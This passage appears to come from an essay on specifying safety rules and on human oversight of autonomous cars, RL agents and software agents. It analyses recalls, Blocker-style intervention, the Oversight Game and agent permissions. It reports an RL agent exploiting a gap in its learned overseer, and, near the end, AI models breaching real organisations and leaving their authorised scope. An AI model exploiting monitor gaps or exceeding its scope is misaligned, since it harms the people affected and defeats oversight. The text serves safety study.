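The engineers could have avoided the check by having the car stay still after every collision. This would have protected the pedestrian even though the software misjudged the impact, but it would also leave taxis standing in traffic after minor collisions. Cruise estimated that before the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test drives are unlikely to include such a rare event, so someone has to anticipate it.

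### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop arm while children get on or off. Drivers in Texas and other states generally have to stop and stay stopped when they meet such a bus. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation that October and described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By its account, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and past the extended stop arm. Nobody was in the car to take over. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably occurred.

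Waymo gave its explanation that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were designed to stop for school buses, but also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which included school buses. A car that had stopped for a bus could therefore classify itself as being in the bus's way and drive on to make room.

Both of these rules are reasonable, and a reviewer reading them separately would probably have approved them. The error was giving the wrong one precedence. The car was physically able to satisfy its constraints, since it could have obeyed the law by standing still.

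The rule about priority vehicles was not new, and according to Waymo it had not caused this behaviour before. The behaviour began with a software release on 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car as blocking a bus it had stopped for. The change to the prediction software thus exposed a flaw in how another part of the software set priorities. A separate safety filter that held the car still until the bus's lights stopped flashing would not have depended on those predictions, though it would still have had to recognise the lights.

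Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The correction reversed the order of the two rules, so that staying stopped took precedence over keeping out of a bus's way. The formal recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

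In one respect this is a good example of revising a specification after deployment. Waymo corrected its fleet about eight weeks after the first known event, and it could update every car because it owned them all. But the incidents continued. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the Austin school district in Texas said in a letter of 20 November that five had happened that month after software updates. Some of those cars may not have had the correction yet, since Waymo was still installing it until the 17th, but that cannot explain the incidents of 2026.

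NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about a driverless Waymo car that encountered a bus picking up children in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

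This seems to be a different fault from the one in the recall. The car had stopped, as the rule required, and then received false information about whether the rule applied. It did not drive on to make room for the bus, so correcting the order of the rules could not have prevented this. According to Lung and Carlson, Waymo met the Austin district in December to discuss collecting data on different light patterns and conditions, which suggests that recognising the signals was also part of the problem.

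Waymo has said that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters every week and that it is confident they do so more safely than human drivers. People often break this law too, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But one bus stop is little evidence of how often Waymo's cars or human drivers break it. A fair comparison would need the number of encounters and violations for both.

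By January 2026, the Austin district had counted about two dozen incidents. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March, which the NTSB added to its investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, although a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited.

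NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents. The remedy may not have worked fully, or it may have corrected one fault and left others that produce the same behaviour. Nothing published so far suggests that the remedy led the cars to do something worse instead, as the rule against the rug did with the delivery robot. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the NTSB's final reports take 12 to 24 months, so this one might not come out until 2027 or early 2028.

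A company can restrict when and where its cars operate before it has a precise rule, as Waymo did in two other 2026 recalls. In one, NHTSA warned that cars on faster roads might slow down for standing water and then drive into it. Waymo tightened the weather conditions under which its cars could operate and updated their maps while it worked on a remedy. In the other, which NHTSA says may affect 3,871 vehicles, cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until its cars could detect such zones.

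Both restrictions are deliberately too broad. They keep cars off some roads that are dry or open, but they cover the omission immediately, and engineers can relax them when the more precise rule is ready. The Austin district had asked Waymo for a similar restriction, to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had fixed the fault, but Waymo refused.

### Specification, perception and testing

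An engineer could object that several of these cases say little about specifications. Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian, Cruise's misjudged a collision, and better testing might have caught both problems. The reports do describe several causes in each case:

| Case | Fault in the rules or assumptions | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk; a one-second delay before braking | changing classifications; a distracted operator; poor risk assessment and supervision |
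| Cruise, 2023 | pulling over counted as safe after some collisions | software mistook the type of collision; a human driver hit the pedestrian first |
| Waymo, autumn 2025 | keeping out of a bus's way took precedence over staying stopped | a new prediction method triggered the conflict |
| Waymo, 12 January 2026 | none established | a remote assistant gave a wrong answer |

The NTSB named the probable cause of the Uber crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, not the design. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Citing the crash purely as an example of a bad specification omits most of what the investigators found.

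One way to separate the causes is to ask whether the machine would have behaved properly if it had perceived everything correctly. Cruise's car probably would have, because its software could already keep it stationary after some types of collision. Waymo's car on 12 January probably would have too, because it had stopped and needed only a correct answer. In Tempe, a consistent, correct label would have helped a great deal, but the software would still not have accounted for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross at that spot.

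The Waymo recall is the clearest specification failure. The cars had already stopped or begun to stop for the bus, so recognizing its lights better would not have helped. The new predictions triggered the fault, but even a car that really is blocking a school bus should wait until the children are clear.

Perception and specification are also harder to separate than the objection implies. Engineers know that sensors and classifiers make mistakes, so a good specification includes what the system should do when they might be wrong. Auto GCAS, for example, switches off when it cannot rely on its sensors. Uber's software gave an object near the road contradictory labels for several seconds, and its designers could have required the car to slow down until the labels settled. They had not, and so the classification error led to a death.

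Testing could have caught some of these faults. A simulation can include a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but a team that overlooked this case in the design may also overlook it in the tests. Waymo reported that its correction had passed validation before the company installed it. If the correction worked as intended, those tests correctly showed that it resolved the conflict between the two rules, but they could not show that the cars would stay stopped when a remote assistant gave them a wrong answer.

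## How the human's role changes as tasks grow more complex

The Waymo car in Austin sent its query about the school bus to a remote assistant in Michigan, whose job was to answer that one question while the car waited. The assistant had not written the car's rules and was not driving it.

The owner of the delivery robot can also play several roles. She is an author when she marks the rug as forbidden, and a supervisor when she walks behind the robot, ready to stop it. If the robot waits for her permission before crossing a wet patch, she is an approver. If she only tells it to be careful with fragile things and lets software work out what that means, she sets a general rule.

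| Role | What the person must know | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| author of forbidden states | every hazard that matters and where its boundary runs | days or weeks, before the machine starts |
| supervisor who intervenes | what the machine is about to do and what would prevent harm | often within a second or two |
| approver of selected actions | what this particular action will lead to | as long as the machine can safely wait |
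| setter of general rules | how software will interpret the rule in situations she will never see | no hurry, but no chance to correct each decision |

As tasks grow more complex, the list of forbidden states becomes too long to write, and the agent makes too many decisions for one person to watch. People then tend to approve only selected actions or to rely on general rules. This saves them work but leaves software to determine what they see and how to apply their instructions.

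### Supervising a machine that controls itself

Engineers were studying these roles decades before neural networks controlled cars. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes supervisory control as an arrangement in which a computer runs a process while people set its starting conditions, monitor it and occasionally adjust it. Its examples include power plants and modern aircraft.

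*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six tasks for the human supervisor: planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, noticing when it fails or finishes, intervening in emergencies, and learning from experience. Writing constraints is part of planning and teaching. A safety filter takes over some of the intervening, but a person still has to notice when the filter or its constraints are wrong.

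Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that the work left to the human operator is harder than it looks. A designer who automates everything she can leaves the operator with the tasks she could not work out how to automate. These tasks may have little in common, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, identified several obstacles for an operator who has to watch a machine and take over when it fails:

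- **Attention.** Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
- **Skill.** Physical skills fade without practice, so a former expert who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner.
- **Knowledge of the situation.** Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.
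- **Judgement.** If a company installed the computer because it decides better than people do, the operator has no good basis for telling which of its decisions are wrong.

*The ironies of human factors*, a 2025 essay, restates the point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be useless in a takeover.

These obstacles are relevant to the Uber crash, in which the operator was looking at her phone. A more conscientious operator might have braked in time. But if the car nearly always drove well, Uber could not expect even conscientious operators to stay alert shift after shift.

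Some obvious remedies don't work well. An alarm can watch for rare faults, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A manager can make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Simulators help operators practise, but only for faults that somebody already knows about.

She recommended shutting a process down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. Operators can shut it down by hand if they have several minutes to work out what is happening. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

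This is a good argument for safety filters, and it applies closely to Auto GCAS, since an unconscious pilot cannot pull up. But Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, and a safety filter could do the same. If the delivery robot's task policy gets worse and keeps heading for the rug, the owner will see only a robot that stays off the rug. A count of the filter's interventions would show her that something had changed.

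### Training software to intervene

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried having a human supervise a reinforcement learning agent for a few hours before software took over the supervision. They wanted the agent to learn a task without a single catastrophic mistake, even at the start of training. Penalties alone could not achieve this, because an agent has to make a mistake before it can learn from the penalty.

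They used three Atari video games and decided for themselves what would count as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. The method had three stages:

1. One of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer blocked it, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty.
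2. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block doubtful actions, since a needless block did less harm than a missed catastrophe.
3. The Blocker replaced the overseer, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the backward reachable tube was hardly larger than the failure set. The overseer only had to see that a catastrophe was imminent and know an action that would prevent it, which did not require being good at the games. This would not be enough for a car on ice, where the fatal mistake may come several seconds before the crash.

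There were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the method reduced deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

The researchers also trained agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, a trained agent avoided the forbidden zone for so long that it forgot the penalty for entering it. Even after mastering the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. This is strong evidence for keeping a filter in place after training, at least while the agent is still learning.

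### How the Blocker failed

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by moving on to the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and the agent rarely died for most of training. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to prevent this because that part of the screen looked different from its training examples. The agent then died almost as often as one without oversight.

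The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labeling mistakes in their 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. They found this fix only after watching videos of the failure, which did no harm because it happened in a game.

The failure shows how a small gap in a constraint can cause repeated trouble. If an agent gets more reward by going through the gap, it will keep returning once it has found it, whereas an agent that moved at random would rarely cause trouble this way. In Pong, where the forbidden zone was easy to recognise and nothing rewarded the agent for entering it, the same Blocker worked on several other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the zone.

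### Why better agents can need more oversight

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time their method would take:

C = t × ρ × N

The total time is C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about 4.4 hours.

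Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, the overseer would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples, just to teach the Blocker to keep a paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might take 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, the researchers expected the oversight to take at least a year.

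Agents that make fewer mistakes provide fewer examples for training their overseer. Similarly, Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training human operators, because those operators rarely get to practise.

In a later summary of the work, Saunders and colleagues called it "prohibitively expensive" to have a person ready to intervene at all times with the algorithms they had. They suggested ways to reduce the human time needed, such as agents that look for catastrophes early in training, Blockers that learn from fewer examples, and software that calls the overseer only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar place. That software must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, because the person watches only when called.

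### Later work on intervention

Researchers have since developed the method in several ways. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) treats learning from interventions as its own field and cites *Trial without Error* for training agents "without a single catastrophe", though this was true in only two of the three games. The same paper describes work by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, in which people train a classifier to recognise unsafe states and a policy learned from human demonstrations then takes over. *Parenting* combines human intervention with learning from people's preferences.

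*UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews methods for training physical robots. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, while in ThriftyDAgger the software decides based on how new or risky the situation is. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a sign that the robot was doing badly, so the supervisor's correction doesn't have to be nearly perfect. HIL-SERL stores human corrections and trains on them alongside the robot's own experience.

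According to *UniIntervene++*, these systems generally still rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and correct it. The paper proposes a second learning agent that does all three and also decides when to give control back. A person can still take over as a last resort. This relieves the operator of most of the work but leaves them waiting for a rare failure, a job Bainbridge thought people could not do.

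### An agent that can ask

An approver doesn't have to watch continuously if the agent asks at the right moments. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study how an agent and its overseer could learn which moments those are. They start with a trained policy that can't be modified and give each party a simple choice at every step. The agent either acts or asks, and at the same time the human either trusts it or oversees it.

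| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | the proposed action goes ahead | the proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | the proposed action goes ahead | the human may replace the action or shut the system down |

The human can therefore intervene only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study situations in which forcing an intervention is impossible or impractical. A safety filter, by contrast, overrides unsafe actions whether or not the agent asks.

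Their main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting in one state. Under two conditions, if the switch does not make the agent worse off, it does not make the human worse off either.

The first condition is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, in which the value each player expects to get can be split as follows:

V_agent = Φ + U_agent

V_human = Φ + U_human

The two players share the term Φ, and each has a separate term, U_agent or U_human, that their own choices cannot affect. The second condition, the "ask-burden assumption", is that the human does not benefit from the questions themselves, so U_human does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking.

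For the proof, suppose acting instead of asking raises the agent's value by 3. This switch cannot change U_agent, so Φ must rise by 3. U_human does not fall, so the human's value rises by at least 3.

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on its two conditions. The simplest way to satisfy both is to give the agent and the human the same reward, and the conclusion then follows immediately because their values are equal. The theorem does not show that an agent trained on some other reward would ask when it should. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as requirements for a designer to meet, and also analyse small departures from them. If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can reduce the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1,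 this bound is 40, a weak guarantee when the penalty for a safety violation is 50, as it was in their test.

They also prove that when the players share a reward and any safe pair of strategies exists, the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce oversight alone without giving up safety. If each correction loses at most ε compared with the original policy, the total loss on the task is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99.

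### The test in Lavaland

Overman and Bayati tested their method in a version of Lavaland, the grid world from the work on inverse reward design. They trained a policy on a map of dirt and grass, then added lava in three places along its usual route. Without oversight, the policy went through all three.

Both players received the same reward. They lost 50 for a violation, 0.1 when the agent asked, 0.1 when the human oversaw, and 0.05 for each step. When the agent asked and the human oversaw, the system picked a random action that did not enter lava. The overseer therefore had to recognise danger but did not need to know the way to the goal.

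Within 2,500 rounds of training, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero. The agent learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and the human player learned to match it. Each intervened about half the time at first and 28.2% of the time by the end, so a real person would still have had to deal with more than a quarter of the decisions.

A second learning program played the human, and both programs learned to avoid lava by entering it in simulation. Overman and Bayati also tested two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on 144 tasks with email, payments and other software tools. In risky situations, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and its partner oversaw 99.8% of the time. In safe situations, the figures were 3.9% and 2.7%. They leave tests with human overseers to future work.

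A person still has to specify what counts as a violation. In Lavaland, the reward already included a penalty of 50 for entering lava. Asking and overseeing together carry a penalty of 0.2, so for a single decision they are worthwhile if the chance of a violation is above 0.4%. If the owner of the delivery robot forgets to list wet floors as a violation, driving through water carries no penalty while each question still carries a penalty of 0.1, so the robot learns not to ask about water.

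The Oversight Game helps an owner who knows what she wants to avoid but cannot watch the agent all the time, whereas inverse reward design is meant for hazards she never thought of.

Other theories make stronger assumptions about the adviser. In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, an agent can pass decisions to an adviser. Kosoy is concerned with "traps", states that permanently limit what the agent can achieve. She proves that the agent can learn to do well if the adviser always avoids traps and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. In his Alignment Newsletter, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah considers both assumptions unrealistic for a human adviser, though he expects Kosoy to relax them. A comment under the newsletter gives a harder case, in which the adviser's approval would not make an action safe because the adviser does not realise that a complicated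 gadget is a robot that can copy itself.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Another possibility is that people remain authors, and that powerful AI helps them write and verify much larger specifications. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious case for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their proposal has three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
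2. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The braking robot is a small example. Its world model is the equation for how speed and distance change, and its specification is that the distance to the wall never drops below zero. The proof shows that the robot can always stop in time if p − v²/(2a) starts at zero or more and the filter keeps it there. The proposal extends this approach to systems far too complex for an engineer to analyse by hand.

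This approach could scale because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A capable AI system could search for the proof and help build the world model, and a small, well-tested program could check the proof. People would not have to understand how the AI system works or watch it continuously. They would need to judge whether the world model and the specification were right, and they could spend months doing so.

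Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model and not to the world. Engineers can model a robot's brakes well, but nobody has a comparable model of a human body or a society. Supporters of formal verification can answer that a world model may include uncertainty, as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does by allowing for any disturbance within a limit. This answer works best for narrow tasks. If the model has to allow for everything people might do in response to an action, the verifier may be unable to prove any useful action safe.

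The specification is at least as hard. In the validation studies, people often misjudged formulas of fewer than a hundred symbols for a grid game, and a rule against harming people would have to cover much more. An AI system could draft the specification, but people would still have to notice what the draft left out.

Nobody appears to have produced such a proof for a general-purpose AI agent. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still lists specification and verification among the areas that need research. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who helped propose guaranteed safe AI, were on its steering committee. The idea has influential support, but it is still a research programme, and developers cannot yet use it to certify an agent.

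### Traffic lights and advanced AI

In an interview discussed in Shah's newsletter, the AI researcher Pushmeet Kohli compared making AI safe with removing bugs from programs. The comparison helps show where explicit specifications work. Programmers already use testing and formal verification to find bugs in critical systems such as traffic lights. Kohli thought researchers could develop similar techniques for machine learning, although he considered finding the right specification a major challenge.

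Shah liked the analogy but thought it did not hold for advanced AI. Mistakes with either traffic lights or advanced AI can be very serious. He guessed that people can formally specify what the lights must not do, but said that for advanced AI "we can't provide a formal specification of what we want".

A central rule for a crossroads fits on one line of temporal logic:

G ¬(green_north-south ∧ green_east-west)

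A safety rule for the traffic lights at a crossroads can require that the two directions never have a green light at the same time. The rule is short because it only has to cover the lights. It doesn't guarantee that no one will be hurt at the crossroads, which depends on drivers, brakes and the weather. No comparable rule exists for an assistant that can write emails, spend money and run programs, since the same action can be helpful in one case and harmful in another.

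An engineer who cannot define harm may still be able to specify that an agent must not spend more than £100, just as she can specify how traffic lights must behave without describing every accident. Shah and Kohli disagree about how far such partial specifications can go. The comparison with traffic lights alone does not settle their disagreement, but it does suggest looking for parts of a system that resemble a traffic light, with few variables and a clear line between allowed and forbidden.

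### Permissions instead of regions of space

Software agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks with tools such as email, files and web browsers. People constrain them with permissions, which control the accounts, files or commands an agent can use, and scopes, which define the tasks or targets its user has authorised.

These limits are often easier to enforce than a boundary on the floor, because a computer can block access to a file, whereas a robot has to start braking before it reaches the rug. But a filter can slow a robot as it nears a wall, while software boundaries have no equivalent of distance, so an agent may give no gradual warning before it deletes a folder.

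Suppose the owner of the delivery robot asks a software agent to book a plumber and lets it send emails. The agent can then also write to her employer, because the permission doesn't specify recipients, which is another case of the missing-variable problem. Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. If one lets the agent read her private files and another lets it fill in web forms, the agent can publish the files. A reviewer who checks each permission separately will miss this.

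An approver has to notice when a request lacks a detail the agent needs, and somebody has to supply that detail before the agent acts. In one task from ToolEmu, the collection that Overman and Bayati used for their language models, the user asks an agent to place a first trade on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, without saying what to buy or how much. In another, an agent may give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. A rule based on permissions alone would allow either mistake, because the agent has permission to trade or to unlock the door.

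### General rules that software interprets

An owner who cannot list every forbidden email might write a general rule, such as "Do not reveal private data". In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) use this rule to explain how software can translate ordinary language into a cost function for constrained reinforcement learning. Their own framework learns the constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour. It reduced violations in a small text-based navigation world, in an experiment they describe as a proof of concept.

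The owner's rule is easy to write and read, but the cost function that enforces it may be a neural network, which she cannot read. She doesn't know whether it will treat her phone number as private when the plumber needs to call her, or whether it will recognise a photograph of her passport.

Writing rules gives a person the most influence over an agent, because one rule can govern thousands of decisions. But if the person misunderstands something when writing a rule, the agent repeats the mistake each time it applies that rule, whereas an approver who misreads one request makes only one mistake.

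### Human oversight in the 2026 Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, draws on a meeting in May 2026 and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It does not rely on any one of these roles. Human oversight is only one of the ten principles in its companion report on agents. Five others call for agents to have a traceable identity, pass validation before deployment, withstand attacks, stay stable when working with other agents, and have safeguards while they run.

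Least privilege, interruptibility, legibility and auditability make the overseer's job more realistic. Least privilege gives an agent only the access it needs, which leaves fewer actions to watch. Interruptibility lets people stop the agent, legibility lets them follow its behaviour, and auditability lets them examine that behaviour afterwards. Without them, an overseer would be in the impossible position Bainbridge described, responsible for a system they could neither understand nor stop in time.

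Bengio and colleagues say that the evidence for the principles varies, and that no single company or group can make agents safe on its own. They add that AI developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight itself. Saunders and colleagues could check their Blocker by watching videos of a simple game, but someone who oversees an AI system that reviews thousands of software changes has no such easy check.

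### How people approve and interrupt agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. New users let the agent act without approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

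These figures suggest that people change roles as they gain experience. They begin as approvers who check each action, and many then become supervisors who let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This may use their time well, because an experienced programmer can recognise a bad approach early. But a supervisor has to notice problems without being asked to check, and some actions finish before anyone can interrupt them.

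In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic says that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. Nearly all the requests may have been harmless and the users may have read them carefully, or they may have stopped reading. To find out which, researchers would have to include some requests that a careful user should refuse and count how many people approve them.

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 would do serious harm. The user would see one harmful request every five working days, among 999 harmless ones. She would soon learn that approving was nearly always right, and her attention would fade for the same reason it did in Bainbridge's operators. A designer could make the agent ask less often, so that each question was more likely to matter. The software that chose the questions would then have to detect the dangerous requests, which was also the hard part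 for the Blocker.

### Boundaries set wrongly and boundaries not respected

Two events in 2026 show different ways a boundary around an agent can fail. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during tests that people had misconfigured. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

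A boundary is set wrongly if the agent could obey it exactly and still do what the boundary was meant to prevent. For example, a tester might mean to confine an agent to a simulated network but leave it connected to the internet. The written failure set omits the use of that connection, so a filter that enforces the settings perfectly will allow it. The people responsible have to correct the settings, and they can look for such mistakes by trying to reach forbidden systems from inside the test environment before the agent starts.

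An agent fails to respect a boundary when it takes an action that the boundary correctly rules out. Writing a clearer boundary may not help in that case. Engineers need to either enforce the boundary outside the agent, for instance by blocking its network traffic, or train the agent to follow its instructions.

Both faults can occur together, because people often state the same boundary twice. They may instruct an agent to attack only the test machines but configure the network so that it can reach others. If the agent then attacks an outside machine, the settings were wrong and the agent also ignored its instructions. If the instructions had wrongly described every reachable machine as part of the test, the agent could have done the same damage while following them. Investigators therefore need to check both the agent's instructions and its permissions.
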